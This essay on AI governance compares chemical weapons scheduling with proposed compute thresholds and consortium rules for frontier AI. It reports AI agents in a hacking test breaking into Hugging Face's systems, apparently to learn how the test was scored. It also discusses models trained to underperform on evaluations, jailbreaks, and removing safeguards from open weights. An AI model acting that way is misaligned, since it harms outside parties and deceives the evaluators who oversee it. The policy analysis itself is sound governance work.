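Monitoring works only while customers' requests pass through the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that very little can then prevent the model's spread, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. The third premise therefore fails for open-weight models, and it would fail for a closed model if someone stole its weights.

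The theft of a drum of phosgene is a more limited loss than the theft of a model, because the thief needs a plant and raw materials to make more phosgene, while a copied model works as well as the original and can be copied again. Governments could also reduce the amount of a chemical in circulation by moving it to a stricter schedule, even after years of trade, but reclassifying a published model would not remove existing copies.

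Defenders of the economic argument can use this in their favour. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. If that remains roughly true, and a generation lasts between 6 and 24 months, restricting a closed model limits access to its capabilities for only about that long, until an open model matches them. Giving up revenue for such a delay may seem pointless.

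The delay before open models catch up can still be worth having. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a year's head start lets engineers repair many of them. The delay also depends on what governments allow. A boundary on development would apply to those who publish weights as well as those who sell access, so enforcing it would stop open models from catching up. The delay is a good reason to decide before release, since a later decision may come too late.

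#### One model for help and harm

As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak that worried the US government consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do this too, and that defenders rely on this capability every day. The two sides could both be right about the facts, because the same list of flaws can help an engineer fix the code or an intruder attack it.

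Klyman and Piliero contrast AI with nuclear power, where a state can run reactors without the two processes that make bomb material. They see no equivalent line between peaceful and harmful AI systems. Phosgene is a closer comparison, because the same gas serves as a raw material and a weapon. But phosgene that a factory has turned into plastic can no longer go into a shell, and inspectors can compare what came in with what went out. An AI model isn't used up, so the same model can help an engineer and then a hacker without any change in stocks for inspectors to detect.

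An alternative is to regulate uses of AI instead of models. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that treating AI like nuclear technology distracts from practical governance of each sector. Rules for banks or hospitals could preserve most of AI's lawful value in those sectors, but they would do much less about an intruder who works outside any regulated sector and does not intend to obey the rules.

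### The incentive to release early

If widely used models faced lighter controls, every developer with a model near the boundary would want as many users as possible before anyone classified it. Even a company that believed in good faith that its model was safe would have this reason to hurry.

Mass release can happen very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that the company included the model in several existing subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, after which customers would need usage credits. Three days after the launch, Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure may include everyone who could have used the model, and there is no sign that the company was seeking an exemption, since none existed. But any developer with a large subscriber base could release a model as widely and as quickly.

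A chemical company cannot multiply its output a thousandfold in three days, because it has to build a plant and find buyers, which gives governments time to notice. Large chemical production is also fair evidence that customers depend on the product. Weiss Ratings argues that three days of free access to a model does not show such dependence, because few customers can have built anything on it yet.

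A consortium could reduce the incentive by ignoring use that began after it announced a review, or by counting only customers who had depended on a model for a year. The first rule would favour established companies over newcomers. The second would still reward a developer that released early and avoided notice for long enough. Measuring added value would help more, because a company cannot raise it just by giving a model away, but this measure has the least data available.

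### Danger before any sale

Counting an AI system's customers does not help to control harm that comes from the developer's own operations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. During the testing, a group of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. No customer had asked for the attack, and monitoring the public's use of AI would not have prevented it.

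Anthropic's prospectus also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of unintended results from letting AI act by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports another warning in the prospectus, that using AI to speed up the company's own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safeguards.

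A defender of a commercial exemption could answer that a model under test has no customers, so it would stay in the strict tier until release. But release would then loosen the controls on a model that had not changed. A long period of wide use without serious harm would be a better reason to relax them, because it is some evidence of safety. The consortium could consider that record directly instead of using sales, though, and a model with modest sales could have such a record too.

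### Separating access from capability

The best reply to these objections is that developers can sell a model's ordinary abilities widely and keep its dangerous ones for a few trusted users, so a consortium does not have to choose between banning a model and selling all of it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and tightly limited access to Mythos 5 because of fears about cyberattacks. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also one model with different safeguards.

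OpenAI does something similar within a single product, GPT-6 Astra, by letting only a small group of testers use its full cyber functions. Accountants and novelists probably never notice the restriction, but security engineers do, because some of their legitimate work looks like an attack. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

These arrangements weaken both the economic argument for lighter controls and the objections to it. If a developer can remove the dangerous functions and keep nearly all its customers, strict control of those functions costs little, so commercial value is little reason to relax it.

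Restricting a model's functions is easier than restricting who can use it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company shut out everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. A consortium that wanted to admit only approved users would have to give developers time to build the checks. Safeguards on a public version would not have stopped OpenAI's agents either, because they were running inside the company's own test.

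#### The comparison with mixtures

The Convention deals with a similar problem in its exemption for dilute mixtures, which depends partly on how easily someone could recover the chemical. Fable 5.1 is a little like the diluted product, and Mythos 5.1 like the concentrate. Ease of recovery is a good test for models too, and evaluators are in effect trying to measure it when they spend weeks looking for jailbreaks.

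Safeguards differ from dilution because they leave the dangerous ability intact in the model's weights, whereas dilution reduces the amount of the chemical in each litre. Recovering a diluted chemical takes equipment and effort for every batch, and yields only what the batch contained. One person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and everyone who reads it has the same access. Developers do have one advantage over chemical companies, because they can block a known jailbreak for all their customers at once, while a chemical company can do nothing about a drum it has already sold.

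The mixtures exemption does not extend to Schedule 1, so a consortium that judged an ability as dangerous as a nerve agent could not cite the treaty as a precedent for exempting a guarded version. The precedent is more useful for abilities that resemble Schedule 2 precursors, which are dangerous if misused but at least one step away from a weapon.

A chemical's maker also keeps its duties when it dilutes the chemical before sale. A plant that makes enough thiodiglycol must declare it even if it sells only weak solutions. Similarly, customers of Fable 5.1 could face light rules while Anthropic, which holds the full model, remained under strict ones. This would preserve most of the commercial value, since nearly all customers pay for answers and don't need the weights. It would not work for open-weight models, because everyone who downloads one gets the full model.

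## Three ways to draw a consortium's reserved frontier

A consortium has to turn arguments about danger and value into a rule that a developer can read before starting work. Several groups have drafted such rules. Most draw the line by training compute, and the most detailed ones give commercial success no formal weight. Some drafts would reserve work above the line for a consortium, and others would ban it entirely.

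### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the plan closest to a reserved frontier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that could do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other such development.

The paper describes the boundary in two ways, as a "defined capability level" and as a threshold of computing power. Only the compute threshold has a number, 10²⁴ FLOP, which a footnote suggests given what frontier models used in 2023. Governments would order cloud companies to block training runs above the threshold, which should be practical because these companies already track the size of customers' runs. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the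 rules.

Another footnote describes two thresholds on the scale but gives no figures for either. Developers could continue above a "Frontier Threshold" under monitoring and audits by their own governments, but training above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be prohibited by default.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the line to apply before training because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, and a test of the finished model could come too late. They also want the limit to fall over time as algorithms improve. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to build provably safe systems with the same abilities, and only then move slowly to more capable ones.

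The paper says narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before, but a compute limit applies to narrow and general systems alike. ESM3, a protein model, used about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly the suggested limit. MAGIC would need an explicit exemption for narrow models, and the exemption would need its own test for danger, since a narrow biology model can also be hazardous.

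MAGIC's boundary does not take commercial use into account. The paper's precedents include chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and leaded petrol. Governments phased out both despite their large markets, and industry could move to a substitute in each case. By contrast, the Convention controls phosgene less strictly because industry uses it widely.

Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute. With everyone else under the cap, the consortium would have no rival to race, so it could take its time.

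### Drafts that ban large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would reserve nothing for a consortium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody can do it safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits.

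| Training run | Rule in both drafts |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and a company could hardly use a small cluster to cross the upper one in secret.

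The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend this low limit by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They say they would prefer a limit based on capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

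#### The carve-outs

Both drafts allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the MIRI agreement, a technical body grants these exceptions, and any member of the governing council can veto that body's decisions. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council to grant an exception, which is ten votes if every member votes. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats but have no veto.

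In both drafts, the head of the technical staff must also consider the activity safe. Usefulness may explain why medicine and driving are listed as examples, but it is not enough by itself, so a company could not get an exception for a chatbot just by showing that it was popular.

The book's draft lets the council change the general limit by a simple majority. With every member voting, it would therefore take ten votes to exempt one kind of medical model but only eight to raise the limit for everybody. It would make more sense for the wider change to need the larger majority.

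#### Banning or reserving

A ban makes sense if nobody knows how to build the most advanced systems safely, because an international laboratory could lose control of one just as a company could. A reserved frontier assumes that the consortium would be safer than the companies it replaced, through better security, less hurry or both.

The two approaches overlap. MAGIC would stop building if it could not show that its systems were safe, and Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their ban. A ban could therefore become a reserved frontier once the science improved.

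### Newer proposals

The clearest consortium proposal since MAGIC is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought presents it as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation in which member countries held shares.

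Members of this "Intelsat for AGI" could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The compute threshold would determine which models need approval, and a specific dangerous capability would affect whether they get it. That seems better than treating compute itself as the danger.

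The limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, partly because training runs grew between 2023 and 2026 and partly because there is little agreement about where danger begins.

Forethought's draft gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Decisions on a list of major subjects need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The list includes releasing a model, publishing its weights and amending the treaty. The draft leaves the compute limit to the organisation, and moving it is not on the list, so the United States could apparently move it alone.

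Other recent plans focus more on building frontier models together than on keeping others out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could and should build frontier models jointly to protect their sovereignty and competitiveness. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies, and argues that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. A consortium without China, however, would have to enforce its line against a non-member that is one of the two leading AI powers.

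Some schemes divide systems or licences into tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) puts systems of 10²⁷ FLOP with the potential for AGI in a tier where an international agency must approve the safety plan in advance. National authorities approve the risk assessments for systems just below that tier. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three kinds of licence, beginning with one for training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

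Several proposals draw on chemical weapons control, but mostly on its inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the Convention as a model of transparency, verification and coordinated enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) looks at the OPCW's powers and governance. Scher and colleagues borrow the Convention's challenge inspections and parts of its procedure for settling disputes. None of these proposals appears to use the Convention's criteria for assigning chemicals to schedules.

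### Three illustrative rules

The rules below sort AI models the way the Convention sorts chemicals. They are illustrations with invented numbers, although parts resemble the published plans. Each rule assumes that the consortium's evaluators score a model's danger from 0 to 10.

- Danger alone: the consortium reserves every model that scores 7 or more.
- Commercial override: the consortium reserves every model that scores 7 or more, unless at least 10 million people lawfully use it.
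- Tiers: the consortium reserves every model that scores 7 or more, however many people use it. A model that scores 4 to 6 needs outside testing and approval before each release. If at least 10 million people use it and its developer can monitor and withdraw it, the developer may release an update first and have it tested within 30 days.

Anyone may develop and sell a model that falls outside these rules. The number of users stands in for economic value because it is easy to follow, though the value a model adds over the next best one would be a fairer measure.

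Under the tiered rule, a large market makes duties less disruptive but does not remove them. A developer with many customers can usually afford the testing, but halting updates until they are approved would hurt those customers, so the rule relaxes the duty to wait for approval.

#### Where the score comes from

A danger score has to measure what a model can do, whatever its size. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends that governments list high-risk capabilities in detail and then test for them. One suggested test is whether a model can write working attacks on deliberately flawed software in an isolated environment. The paper also warns that a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable synthesis. A score of 7 should therefore mean that the model can complete a dangerous task or substantially help someone else do so.

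Evaluators can't score a model until it is at least partly trained, but a boundary on development has to apply before training starts. All three rules would therefore need a compute limit above which developers must ask permission to train. The MIRI agreement offers a way to combine this limit with scoring, because its technical body can request checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) and pause training if they look worrying. A developer whose checkpoint scored 7 would have to stop training.

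### Four invented models

Suppose the evaluators have scored four models:

- Heron scores 8 and has no users, because its developer has not released it.
- Kestrel also scores 8 and has 50 million users, all of whom reach it through its developer's servers.
- Plover scores 5. Its weights are public, and nobody knows how many people run it.
- Wren scores 2 and has 200 million users, many of whom use it to draft emails.

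| Model | Danger alone | Commercial override | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Kestrel | Reserved | Open | Reserved |
| Plover | Open | Open | Approval before each release |
| Wren | Open | Open | Open |

The rules agree about Heron and Wren. Heron is dangerous but has no customers, so there is no commercial use to protect. Wren is weak, and its popularity does not make it more dangerous.

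Evaluators gave Kestrel and Heron the same score, but the override lets Kestrel's developer keep selling it because 50 million people use it. This is roughly how phosgene, which is dangerous enough for the strictest schedule, ended up on the lightest one.

Plover faces duties only under the tiered rule, since the other two rules treat a score of 6 like a score of 0. Its developer cannot use the concession for popular models, because it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The developer must get approval before it publishes a new version.

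### Changing one model

Each rule gives Heron's developer a reason to change something. The table holds the rules fixed and varies Heron's score and number of users.

| Heron's score and users | Danger alone | Commercial override | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, no users | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| 8, 12 million users | Reserved | Open | Reserved |
| 6, no users | Open | Open | Approval before each release |
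| 6, 12 million users | Open | Open | Release first, testing within 30 days |

Suppose the developer gives Heron away before the evaluators score it, and 12 million people sign up. Under the override, the consortium can no longer reserve the model, although the model hasn't changed. The override is the easiest of the three rules to game, because free access costs a rich company little and is legal until the evaluators score the model.

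Lowering the score is harder. If the developer removes the dangerous ability, a lower score is correct. But the developer could instead train Heron to do badly on the tests, or submit a version without the tools that customers will later connect to it. If the evaluators then give Heron a 6, no duties apply to it under the danger-only rule.

The developer would gain less from the same trick under the tiered rule. Heron would leave the reserved frontier but remain under control, and evaluators would test it again before each release and might discover what they had missed.

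The tiered rule also has a loophole, in the table's last row. Once the developer has 10 million users, it can release updates up to 30 days before anyone tests them. If one of those updates raised Heron from 6 to 8, millions of people could use a reserved model for up to a month. The consortium should therefore not allow this delay for any update that involves a lot of new training or gives the model new tools.

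### Danger alone

#### Who decides

Technical staff would score each model, and member states would set the score at which the consortium reserves a model. This division could work as it does in the MIRI agreement, where the head of the technical body can change a compute limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The Convention's procedure for revising its schedules is much slower.

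The council's vetoes are a weakness. If either founding member had a national champion that sold Kestrel, that member could let an emergency limit lapse by refusing to extend it. Emergency limits should instead stay in force until a majority votes to end them.

#### Models already on sale

Suppose Kestrel scored 6 when it went on sale, and a year later the consortium lowers the reserved level from 7 to 6. The consortium could order Kestrel's developer to withdraw the model at once, to freeze it in its present form, or to stop selling it by a set date.

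Immediate withdrawal is hard on customers. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no time to prepare when the models were suspended in June 2026. The US order that led to the suspension covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

Scher and colleagues prefer a freeze. They count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Under the agreement, people could keep running these models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP. This suits their purpose because they fear what future models might do and did not think existing ones were clearly capable of much harm. They accept that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments would have to control its use as well.

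A freeze would therefore not be enough for Kestrel, which evaluators now consider too dangerous to sell. If the developer can reliably block the model's dangerous functions, the best course would be to do so immediately and give ordinary customers a few months to move to another model. Otherwise, only immediate withdrawal would comply with the rule.

#### The main objection

Critics could say that the danger-only rule ignores the loss to 50 million users. A mistaken score could deprive them all of a useful model.

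Supporters can reply that states may consider the economic effects when they choose the reserved level. If reserving everything above 5 would close half the industry for little gain in safety, they can choose 7. They would then apply that level to every model, however many customers it has, so a developer could not gain an exemption by attracting users with a free trial.

This responds well to the complaint that the rule ignores costs, but less well to the risk of error, because present tests could easily score the same model 6 one month and 7 the next. Developers would need a quick appeal and a second team of evaluators, and the model should stay off the market in the meantime if the suspected harm is severe.

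### Commercial override

#### Who decides

The consortium would need evaluators to measure danger and people to count users. Most of the user figures would come from the developer, which would have a reason to overcount. It might count one person with three accounts as three users, or include 10 million phone owners who never open the model their phone maker installed.

A vote might be safer than an automatic exemption. The consortium could exempt a dangerous model only if two-thirds of its members agreed that it was too widely needed to withdraw, with the developer's home government abstaining. The book's draft treaty requires the same majority for its carve-outs. A vote would also be closer to the Convention's history, since governments chose phosgene's schedule after long negotiations, not by applying an automatic sales threshold.

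#### Models already on sale

Kestrel's customers would notice no change when the line moved, because its 50 million users would keep it exempt wherever the consortium set the level. Each time the consortium tightened the rule, it would restrict new models, including those from smaller competitors of Kestrel's developer, and leave established ones alone. This would give the largest companies a reason to support tighter rules.

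Oddly, the exemption could also end because Kestrel's users gradually left. If their number fell to 9 million, the consortium would have to reserve the model, and the remaining customers would lose it.

New versions raise a further problem. If the original's users count toward Kestrel 2's exemption, the exemption may never end, and it will cover steadily more capable models. If Kestrel 2 starts from zero, the developer has a reason to keep selling the old version, even if the new one has better safeguards.

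#### The main objection

The override does not reduce the hazard, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when it becomes popular. In the worst case, the override exempts the models that the most potential attackers can reach.

Supporters can point out that phosgene is still dangerous too, and that its producers are subject to declaration and inspection. The consortium could similarly allow sales of Kestrel on condition that the weights stay secret, the developer monitors use, and only approved customers get the riskiest functions.

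Those conditions might well be enough for some models. But if they are enough for Kestrel, they make it acceptable regardless of how many users it has. A small company with only 500 customers should then be allowed to sell an equally dangerous model if it could meet the same conditions. If the conditions are not enough, having 50 million users does not make Kestrel acceptable.

### Tiers

#### Who decides

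Under the tiered rule, technical staff would score the models, and the council would set the duties for the middle tier (scores of 4 to 6) by ordinary majority, taking economic evidence into account. A mistake in that tier would usually mean too much paperwork or too little testing, and the council could correct it.

Raising the reserved level should be harder than lowering it. A simple majority could be enough to lower it, which would reserve more models, while raising it could require the double two-thirds majority that Forethought suggests for major decisions. The level would be fixed in that no single product's sales could change it, but members could revise it as they learned more about the harm models do.

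The compute limit that triggers a request for permission would need to be revised separately and more often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in two years. Staff could lower the limit on a published schedule without asking the council to reconsider what counts as dangerous.

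#### Models already on sale

A model that moves from 3 to 5 could stay on sale while evaluators test it, and customers might not notice the change. A model that reaches 7 would have to leave the market on the same terms as under the danger-only rule, regardless of how many customers it had.

Plover is the difficult case because, if the consortium lowered the reserved level to 5, Plover would formally become part of the reserved frontier, but people around the world would keep running copies of it. The MIRI agreement accepts that governments cannot stop people from using published weights and tries to prevent only large modifications.

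Even that protection is limited. At the rate MIRI assumes, 16 H100 chips could complete 10²³ FLOP of further training in about ten weeks without breaching the agreement's post-training limit. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. The consortium has its best chance to control an open-weight model before publication, so Plover's developer needs approval first, and evaluators should score such a model as it would perform without its safeguards. They should also allow for some improvement by users. If a few weeks of further training could raise Plover's score from 5 to 7, its developer should not publish it.

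#### The main objection

Commercial interests could still influence where members set the reserved level. A government whose companies earn billions from models that score 8 would have every reason to argue for a level of 9. The Convention's negotiators wrote their commercial criterion down, but this rule would appear to ignore the market even though members had set the level so that no popular product was affected.

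The consortium could make this harder by describing the level as a kind of harm before it scores any product. For instance, it might reserve any model that would let a person with basic scientific training make a known nerve agent. A government that wanted a higher level would have to argue in public that such help was acceptable, which is a harder case to make than one about jobs and customers.

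This would not remove the pressure, because governments could still try to influence the evaluators or dispute what "basic training" means. Members could also write an exception into the rule for an industry they considered too important to restrict. Any such exception should have an end date, so that members have to vote again to keep it.
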